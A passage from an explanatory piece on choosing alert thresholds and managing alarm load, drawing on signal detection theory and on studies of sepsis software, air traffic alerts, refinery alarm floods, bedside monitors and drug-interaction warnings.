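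A larger randomised test, the EDITH trial, began in England in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image, according to 张's Xinhua article *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). If the results are good, some images may need only one radiologist in future.

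A programme can't just copy another's risk scores, though. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give 10% of examinations a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% received one. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar problem with Google's mammography software at 12 English sites, where the live cases differed enough from the earlier test images that the threshold needed recalibration.

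## Setting the threshold at which an alert sounds

Software that scores mammograms or valve commands for risk needs a threshold above which it sounds an alert. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar in the Second World War, helps designers choose that threshold. They need to know how well the software separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, how rare the dangerous cases are, and how much harm missed dangers and false alarms each cause.

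### Two overlapping distributions

The risk scores of harmless actions in the control room form a bell-shaped curve called a normal distribution. Most are close to the average, but a few are much higher because a sensor is faulty or the command is unusual. The scores of harmful actions form a second curve with a higher average. The two curves overlap, so wherever the designer sets the threshold, some harmful actions score below it (misses) and some harmless ones score above it (false alarms).

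The software's sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and the simplest version of the theory assumes it is the same for both curves. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. With a higher d′, the curves overlap less and the software can make fewer errors of both kinds. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, so it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

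Suppose the control room's software has a d′ of 3.29. If the average harmless action scores 0, the average harmful one scores 3.29. The table shows three possible thresholds for a day with 998 harmless actions and 2 harmful ones.

| Threshold | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions flagged | Alerts per day | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 95% | 52 | 4% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 83% | 12 | 14% |
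| 3.090 | 0.1% | 58% | 2 | 54% |

With the middle threshold, the software flags about 10 harmless actions and an average of 1.7 harmful ones, which gives a positive predictive value of 14%. The earlier example had the same number of false alarms but a positive predictive value of 17%, because it assumed that the software caught both harmful actions.

People use the term "false alarm rate" for two figures. In signal detection theory it means the share of harmless cases that set off an alert, which is 1% for the middle threshold. Elsewhere it often means the share of alerts that are false, which is 86% for the same threshold. A buyer who hears that a system has a 1% false alarm rate should ask which figure the seller means.

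A d′ of 3.29 is optimistic, because values of 3 or more are rare, according to Scurich, John and Burns. Their paper, *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, lists published values of 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying a face, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. With a d′ of 2, the control room's software would have to flag about 36% of harmless actions, or 360 a day, to catch 95% of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harmful actions, so reducing both errors requires software that separates the two groups better.

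### Weighing misses against false alarms

The likelihood ratio at any score is the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the harmless one. It is how many times more likely a harmful action is to get that score than a harmless action. In the control room, the ratio is 1 at a score of 1.645, where the curves cross, about 9 at 2.326, and about 116 at 3.090.

Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, and let f₁ and f₀ be the heights of the harmful and harmless curves at a particular score. The software should raise an alert at that score if staying silent would do more harm on average than a needless alert:

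p × f₁ × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × f₀ × (cost of a false alarm).

Rearranging this gives the likelihood ratio, f₁/f₀, above which an alert is worthwhile. This value is called β:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The score that corresponds to β is d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

In the control room p is 0.002, so (1 − p)/p is 499. If a miss is as bad as 499 false alarms, β is 1 and the best threshold is 1.645, the lowest in the table. The middle threshold is best if a miss is as bad as 53 false alarms, and the highest is best if a miss is as bad as about four.

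How much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a value judgement that no calculation can supply, as Scurich and colleagues point out, but a designer can express it in operator time. If an operator needs five minutes to look into a false alarm, 499 false alarms take about 42 hours. Someone who sets β to 1 is therefore willing to spend up to 42 hours of an operator's time to prevent one more miss. That seems reasonable for an action that could kill somebody but excessive for one that would spoil a batch of product.

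An employee who intends harm and learns where a fixed threshold is can try to keep each command just below it. The US Transportation Security Administration avoids this problem when it picks passengers for quicker airport screening. According to Scurich and colleagues, passengers with safer scores are more likely to be selected, but no score guarantees selection. The control room could similarly send a few randomly chosen low-scoring commands to the operator each day.

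### Adding the operator

The formula for β treats every true alert as if it stopped the harmful action. In practice the operator has to notice the alert, examine the action and decide correctly. Operators who receive 52 alerts a day, of which about 50 are false, may do this less well than operators who receive two.

The response rates in the next table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the point, and they don't come from any experiment.

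| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged | True alerts handled correctly (assumed) | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| 2.326 | 83% | 80% | 67% |
| 3.090 | 58% | 95% | 55% |

On these assumptions, the lowest threshold is the worst of the three once the operator is included, although it is the best for the software alone. It would let an average of 1.24 harmful actions a day go ahead, compared with 0.67 for the middle threshold.

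The result depends heavily on the response rate at the lowest threshold. If operators handled more than about 70% of true alerts correctly there, and the other rates stayed the same, that threshold would again stop the most harmful actions. One reason to doubt that operators would reach this rate is the time alerts take. At five minutes each, 52 alerts take more than four hours of an eight-hour shift, while 12 take one hour.

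Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the machine and the person as two imperfect detectors whose errors are partly correlated. They showed that the usual practice of choosing the best threshold for the machine alone does not give the best results for the two together, and that designers could gain a lot by allowing for the operator's workload.

The operator also has a threshold, the amount of evidence they want before they stop an action. After an alert they should need less evidence than usual, because an alert means danger is more likely. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) reports that earlier research suggests people adjust in this direction but not far enough. So even an operator who takes every alert seriously may underuse the alerts.

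### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when the alert sounds, and reliance means trusting all is well when it is silent. Joachim Meyer, who drew this distinction in papers from 2001 and 2004, argued that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. By this reasoning, a low threshold makes operators slower to believe an alert but frees them to do other work while the system is silent.

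When danger is rare, operators can't easily judge from experience how far to rely on a system. In the control room, when the software stays silent, it is correct 99.99% of the time at the lowest threshold and 99.92% at the highest. Even software that never raised an alert would be correct 99.8% of the time. An operator would hardly notice the difference between these figures, yet the software misses about eight times as many harmful actions at the highest threshold as at the lowest.

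Compliance is easier to study, because researchers can count how many alarms people answer. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students do a task while alarms sounded, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms being true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none. Students responded somewhat more often to more urgent alarms.

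Matching, or answering the same percentage of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Matching would also change the best threshold for the control room to the highest of the three. If operators answered 4% of alerts at the lowest threshold, 14% at the middle one and 54% at the highest, they would stop about 3%, 12% and 31% of harmful actions. The lowest threshold is best if operators always respond correctly, and the middle one is best on the assumptions in the earlier table, so a designer needs to know how operators respond to choose sensibly among the three.

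### Evidence for and against the cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people may ignore true ones or respond to them late. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The students in Bliss's study behaved this way, but some later studies found little or no sign of the effect.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, which simulated flying. They also watched a display for aircraft that would come within three miles, with help from an imperfect alert. In the first experiment, the basic version of the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, a lower threshold led to 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

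With the lower threshold, pilots took about a second longer to respond in some conditions, which is a mild cry-wolf effect. But their steering errors fell by about 11%, presumably because they spent less time checking the display when no alert had sounded. They were also much better at telling dangerous aircraft from safe ones, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89.

Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain an improvement that large. They suggested that slower responses gave each conflict more time to develop, which made it easier to judge. The two experiments also used different pilots, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two small groups.

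These results support a fairly low threshold, but not a very low one. Half of the aircraft in the experiments were on a dangerous course, so about 70% of alerts were true even with the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect may be much stronger where danger is rare and most alerts are false.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) came closer to those conditions. In the experiment, 52 volunteers, recruited mainly through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, acted as junior security analysts. They reviewed alarms about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, in less time than it takes to travel between them. They decided whether to pass each alarm to a senior analyst. In one group 25 of the 50 alarms were real attacks, and in the other only 7 were. Nobody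 told the volunteers how reliable the alarms were.

The median volunteer escalated 83% of real attacks in the first group and 86% in the second. The averages were 78% in the first group and 69% in the second, but that difference could be due to chance. The second group took about 40% longer. Real attacks made up a median of 33% of the alarms each volunteer escalated in that group, compared with 80% in the first.

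Base rates explain most of that last difference. Suppose an analyst escalates 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms. If there are 25 of each, 80% of the escalated alarms are real. If there are 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms, 39% of them are. Volunteers in both groups classified about three-quarters of the alarms correctly, so false alarms seem to have taken up their time without making their judgement much worse.

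Evidence from real work is even more reassuring. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Of these, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these included true ones. Those controllers also responded no more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

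A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also reports that aircraft came too close to each other no more often at centres where false alerts were more common. The comparison covers only five centres, which may also have differed in traffic and staffing.

Some air traffic systems perform much worse than these. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were a nuisance to controllers. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 collision alerts from a West African system and judged 313 of them false. Controllers there had only two true alerts in 11 months, so it would be unwise to expect them to respond as well as controllers whose alerts are true about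 half the time.

### Why the results differ

Whether people can check an alert probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments in which a total of 256 people did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while also doing other work. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

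When participants could not check alarms and no more than half of the alarms were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller when they could look at the underlying data, even when checking took more work. Doing a second task at the same time did affect the result, so a check that operators use on a quiet shift may not help as much on a busy one.

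This fits the other studies. The air traffic controllers could see the aircraft on their screens, and the volunteer security analysts had a guide to judging each alarm and no other work to do. People in those positions can check whether an alert is true, so they don't have to decide whether to trust it. The main harm from a false alarm is then the time spent checking it.

The share of true alerts matters too. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true but much more slowly when only 25% were. These figures don't establish a general limit, since the volunteer analysts still caught most attacks when only 14% of alarms were true. But the 1% rate in West Africa is far below the range that most of these experiments tested.

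People also behave differently when more seems to be at stake. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students search blurry images for the number 3 with an imperfect aid. They told some students they were screening for cancer and others they were sorting types of tissue. When the aid was prone to false alarms, students in the cancer group often accepted a small penalty to look again, whether or not it had raised an alarm. Students in the tissue group with the same aid did this much less often.

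That result goes against Meyer's original idea that false alarms mainly affect compliance, because they also made people less willing to trust the system when it was silent. Extra checking during silence could help control room operators catch events the alarm missed, but it uses up the time that a low threshold is supposed to free.

The control room should make alerts quick to check before deciding how many to allow. An alert about valve 14 could show the pressure reading, the work permit and the reason for the high score. If this cut the time for each check from five minutes to one, the 52 alerts at the lowest threshold would take less than an hour a day. The lowest threshold might then be the best one, though the site would have to measure its operators' responses to know. The site could also use more than one level of alert.

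### Predicting sepsis in hospitals

Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an evaluation of the first version of Epic's sepsis software, based on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If the scores of the two groups formed normal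 curves of equal spread, an AUC of 63% would correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5.

The software flagged nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those flagged had sepsis. It caught 33% of sepsis cases. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have caught almost 20%.

The problem arose partly because Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis at the moment clinicians recognised it. The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so alerts based on those orders were not an independent check on the doctor's judgement.

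In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 82% to 92% for the second version and from 65% to 84% for the first.

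To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | Visits without sepsis flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
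| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

A hospital can't copy another's threshold for sepsis software, just as it can't for mammography software. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The sepsis software performed worse at the two sites that treat only the most complex patients, perhaps because sepsis that begins in the hospital is harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival.

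The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis during the first hour without a blood count available. Wong and colleagues left them out because the software's scores are unreliable in that situation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the software could not have helped any of them, it would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

### Choosing a threshold for sepsis

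A hospital that wants to catch more than 60% of cases has to accept more false alarms. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing anyone its scores, and examined 198,494 visits. A threshold score of 9 best balanced the share of cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged. It caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all visits, but only 11% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

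Choosing the "best balanced" threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Giving the two rates equal weight roughly corresponds to a β of 1. Since 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, one missed case then counts in the formula as much as about 33 false alarms (0.971/0.029). Many doctors would give a missed case of sepsis much more weight than that, which is a reason to set the threshold even lower. But a lower threshold would flag still more patients, and the hospital would gain nothing if staff stopped responding to the alerts.

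The base rate also depends on the definition of sepsis. Under a definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, only 1.2% of the same visits involved sepsis, and 6.8% of the flagged visits were true cases at the best-balanced threshold. Two hospitals may quote different positive predictive values for the same software simply because they define sepsis differently.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether a hospital counts patients or alerts. The software scores a patient many times during a stay, so one patient can set off several false alarms. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using the software's second version without local training. When they counted each patient once, they found 6 false alerts for every true one. When they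 assessed predictions hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse would experience.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell from 62% to 53%, barely better than chance. They think an early false alarm often silenced the alert that would have come just before the patient became septic. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts but left most of the remaining ones false. A hospital that mutes alerts should at least let a sharp rise in the score trigger a new alert during the muted period.

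Another approach is to score fewer patients. Cheng (2026), in *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy*, describes a different tool that researchers tested only on adults with a suspected infection. Suppose a tool catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 20% of patients without sepsis. If 3% of patients have sepsis, 11% of its alerts are true. With the same tool and threshold, 63% are true if 30% have it. But a tool used only on patients with a suspected infection can't help a patient whose infection nobody has suspected.

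These accuracy figures don't measure whether alerts help patients, and the evidence on that is mixed. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An alert reduced the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a randomised trial in Thailand, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

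*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises another randomised study, which found no benefit from an alert for septic shock. The rate of early treatment was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it.

Supporters of sepsis alerts often cite a system called TREWS. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians acted on its alert within three hours. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly. They may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, so the alert may account for only part of the difference.

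In the study of 598 patients, the software also notified a pharmacist automatically. This may have contributed as much to the faster treatment as the software's accuracy did, because a second person could act on the alert if the doctor was busy or had started ignoring it.

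## Grading alerts and limiting how many reach one operator

A designer can set every threshold sensibly and still give the operator too many alarms. Suppose a plant has 500 alarms and each sounds falsely only once a week. The operator gets about three false alarms an hour, and if each takes five minutes to investigate, they fill a quarter of the shift. With 3,000 such alarms, a false one would sound about every 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and the operator could not investigate them all.

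The formula for choosing a single threshold doesn't account for this problem because it weights every false alarm equally. In practice, a false alarm does more harm when the operator is already busy with others.

People who get too many alarms may silence them. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) recounts a 1987 attack that killed 37 sailors on a US warship near Bahrain. Somebody had turned off a radar alarm because its beeping was annoying, and the operator was looking away when the screen flashed a warning of an Iraqi jet. After a fatal Amtrak collision near Baltimore the same year, investigators found that someone had wrapped a locomotive's alarm whistle in tape.

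### Deciding which alarms to keep

Refineries, chemical works and power stations deal with this problem through alarm rationalisation, a review of every alarm that a plant has or might need. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recommends a team with experts from several disciplines. The team checks each alarm against the site's written rules and records why it exists, which on an older plant nobody may know. In the control room, the team could take each of the 500 alarms through five steps:

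1. Justify the alarm by the action it calls for. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) holds that every alarm should have a defined response, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* If the operator has nothing to do when a pump starts normally, the software should record the event silently.
2. Rank the alarm by the harm it could prevent and how soon the operator must act. A pressure that could burst a tank within minutes ranks above a filter that somebody should change this week.
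3. Set the limit early enough for the operator to respond.
4. Add a deadband and a delay, so that the alarm doesn't switch on and off repeatedly when a reading hovers around the limit. With a deadband of 0.2 bar, a pressure alarm that sounds at 8.9 bar clears only when the pressure falls below 8.7. With a delay of 30 seconds, it sounds only if the pressure stays above the limit for that long.
5. Suppress alarms that follow from another. When a pump stops, the flow and pressure beyond it also fall, and the operator may need to see only the pump alarm.

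The limit depends on how fast the danger develops. Suppose a tank's relief valve opens at 10 bar, a blocked outlet raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, and the operator needs 10 minutes to respond. With a 30-second delay, the limit should be no higher than

10 − 0.1 × (10 + 0.5) = 8.95 bar.

If the pressure often reaches 9 bar in normal operation, no limit will give both enough warning and few false alarms. The plant then needs a quicker response, perhaps an automatic one, or different equipment.

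Suppression is probably the riskiest step, because low flow after a pump stops could also come from a burst pipe. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from an association of oil and gas producers, lists suppression by event and by plant state among its methods. The software could suppress the low-flow alarm when a pump stops, but sound it if the flow hasn't recovered within a minute of the restart. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, hiding it for a limited time. Shelving an alarm that guards against severe harm should require a second person's agreement, like any other change to a safeguard.

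Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that plants whose alarm figures are already acceptable deal only with "bad actors", alarms that sound often and needlessly. In a student dissertation on a site that had never managed its alarms, Snelgar found that fixing the causes of the worst ones could reduce the alarm rate by 40%. A team can test proposed changes on the past year's alarm records, and should check whether any change would have silenced a true alarm.

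### How many alarms are too many

Most plants take their targets from three documents: EEMUA 191, a guide by a British association of equipment users, the American standard ISA-18.2, and the international standard IEC 62682. IChemE Safety Centre combines their figures for a single operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes when the plant is stable | About 1 | More than 2 |
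| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than 10 alarms sound in 10 minutes and ends when fewer than 5 sound in the same period. The target for a stable plant is one alarm every 10 minutes, or 144 a day, which assumes that an operator takes about 10 minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading recover. Chemical Engineering reports that thousands a day are common in chemical plants. In the control room, the three false alarms an hour would alone make up half the target.

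These figures draw on ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), which is still current, and on the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191, which EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has replaced. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) replaced a 2014 edition. The ISA and IEC standards are aligned with the new EEMUA guide, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems*. Even so, a designer who writes a target into a contract should take it from the newest edition.

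A daily average can hide a flood of alarms, since 144 alarms a day meets the target even if 100 of them arrive in 10 minutes. Nicolson (2014), in *EEMUA 191*, explains that the 2013 edition therefore assessed upsets separately, by averaging the alarm counts from each day's worst 10 minutes over the month. The monthly average can still hide one very bad day. If the worst 10 minutes bring 5 alarms on 29 days and 150 on the remaining day, the average is 9.8, just within the target of 10.

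The three documents also suggest that about 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms are high priority, the label doesn't help an operator choose which to answer first. But the team shouldn't downgrade a dangerous alarm just to reach 5%.

The standards also set a target that the ten most frequent alarms make up less than 1% of all alarm activations. A plant with 500 alarms cannot meet it, because even if all 500 sounded equally often, any ten would make up 2%. The plant can still use the ranking to find alarms that sound too often.

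An alarm's priority can also determine when it reaches someone. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes an alarm system that works this way for a detector filled with liquid argon at a US physics laboratory. Critical alarms immediately go to one coordinator's phone and to the laboratory's dispatchers, who have a list of experts to call. Non-critical alarms raised outside business hours don't reach staff until business hours begin. A non-critical fault on Friday night might therefore go unreported until Monday, so the laboratory has to be sure that the fault would set off a critical alarm if it got worse.

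### The flood at Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms. Even if they shared them equally, each received about 125 per 10 minutes, more than 12 times the rate that counts as a flood.

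HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. This was one of several failures. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but the false valve reading could still have misled them. A screen comparing the liquid entering the unit with the liquid leaving it might have exposed the error. Deadbands and delays do little to reduce such an alarm flood because many of the alarms are true. Suppressing alarms that follow from another fault would help more, as would a rule for when operators should stop trying to rescue the unit and shut it down.

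### Alerts that report how sure the system is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so the operator can't tell a borderline case from an obvious one. A likelihood alert shows the estimated likelihood of danger, for example with yellow for possible and red for probable. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested coloured and spoken likelihood alerts in 1988 with people who did a tracking task while monitoring a numerical display. The alerts helped them divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

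In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk summarise a later experiment by two of them. People with an ordinary alarm, which was right 43% of the time, answered about 70% of alerts. People whose system divided alerts into red (88% true) and yellow (29% true) answered 99% of the red alerts but only 31% of the yellow.

In a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 44 students supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. The system checked 100 containers, 30 of them defective, and raised 68 alerts. The students had to decide whether to repair each container without any other information about it. The last two columns below are estimated from the share of true alerts in each grade.

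| Alert system | Alerts answered | Defects repaired | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade of alert | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Two grades | 28 of 68 | 18 | 10 |
| Three grades | 29 of 68 | 20 | 9 |

Wiczorek and colleagues found that graded alerts significantly reduced needless repairs but not missed defects. Students with three grades made the fewest wrong decisions overall. However, they answered only 1 of the 34 alerts in the lowest grade, about six of which were for real defects. They may have treated that grade as no alert at all, in which case an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots did no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one.

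The students lost as many points for a missed defect as for a needless repair, so they could sensibly ignore an alert with an 18% chance of being true. In the control room, ignoring an 18% chance that someone is working on the pipe at valve 14 would be reckless, so each grade should come with a required action. A yellow alert could require the operator to look up the work permit, and a red one could hold the command until two people confirm it.

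### Passing cases from one detector to another

Likelihood alerts leave the operator to sort out the uncertain cases. In tiered detection, a sensitive first detector passes the cases it flags to a stricter second one, and the operator hears only about those that both flag. Cazares, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, illustrates this with invented figures for 10,100 pieces of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives:

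| | First detector alone | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 590 | 108 |
| Threats among them | 90 | 88 |
| False alarms | 500 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 81% |

The second detector removes 480 false alarms and misses only two threats. It also examines only 590 items, which matters if it is slow or expensive. But the 10 threats the first detector missed never reach it, so the first threshold should be low.

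The benefit is much smaller if both detectors make the same mistakes. In this example, the second detector wrongly flags 4% of the harmless items it receives. If it wrongly flagged half of them, the operator would get 250 false alarms, and only 26% of alarms would be true.

The control room could use the lowest of its three earlier thresholds, which flags 95% of harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones a day. A second program could then compare each flagged command with the work permits and pressure readings. If that program were as accurate as Cazares's second detector, the operator would get about four alerts a day, nearly half of them true, and would still be alerted to 93% of harmful actions. The highest single threshold also made about half of the alerts true, but it flagged only 58% of harmful actions. Some developers of AI agents filter the agents' actions in two stages for the same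 reason.

### Bedside alarms

An intensive care monitor sounds an alarm when, for example, a patient's heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a limit. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, cites earlier studies in which 72% to 99% of these alarms needed no action, and more recent evidence of up to 94%. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% are "actionable", meaning staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline.

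An alarm can be accurate and still need no action, as when a monitor detects a drop in oxygen that lasts a few seconds and ends by itself. Waiting briefly before sounding the alarm would prevent it, but using more accurate sensors wouldn't. In 2009 Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow estimated from 200 hours of observations in an intensive care unit that a 14-second delay would remove half of the alarms that staff ignored or that had no useful result, and that a 19-second delay would remove two-thirds.

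*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan newborn unit, suggests that modest changes to alarm limits and delays could bring alarms below 10 a day even in busy settings. It also cites analyses in which adjusting delays to patients' conditions did not compromise the monitoring of emergencies. These figures are encouraging, but they only show what new settings could do, so a unit would still need to try them.

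*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that fewer alarms are not enough if important ones come too late or nurses have to spend more time watching patients. Before changing an alarm delay, a hospital could use old recordings to work out how much later each true alarm would have sounded.

If nobody adjusts the alarm settings carefully, nurses may change them themselves. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that false alarms led nurses to ignore the monitors. Researchers also saw nurses move the limits to very high or low values or turn alarms off to reduce the beeping, which may leave a child without a working alarm.

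### Drug alerts

Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, or about 12 per admission. Only about four of the original 48 were clinically significant, so at least eight of the remaining 12 were probably still unnecessary.

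If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a careful doctor should override most of them, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the danger is that overriding becomes a habit and doctors miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

Doctors override alerts less often when the alerts apply to fewer patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about a group of common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. The override rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology.

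Most of the overrides were for patients who had already received one of these painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of warnings for those patients and about 4% for the rest. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again. The alert might be more useful if it showed that history and whether the risk grows with longer use.

Hospitals can also grade drug alerts by how hard they are to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one specialist hospital, reports how often each level of alert led to the interception of a prescription:

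| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

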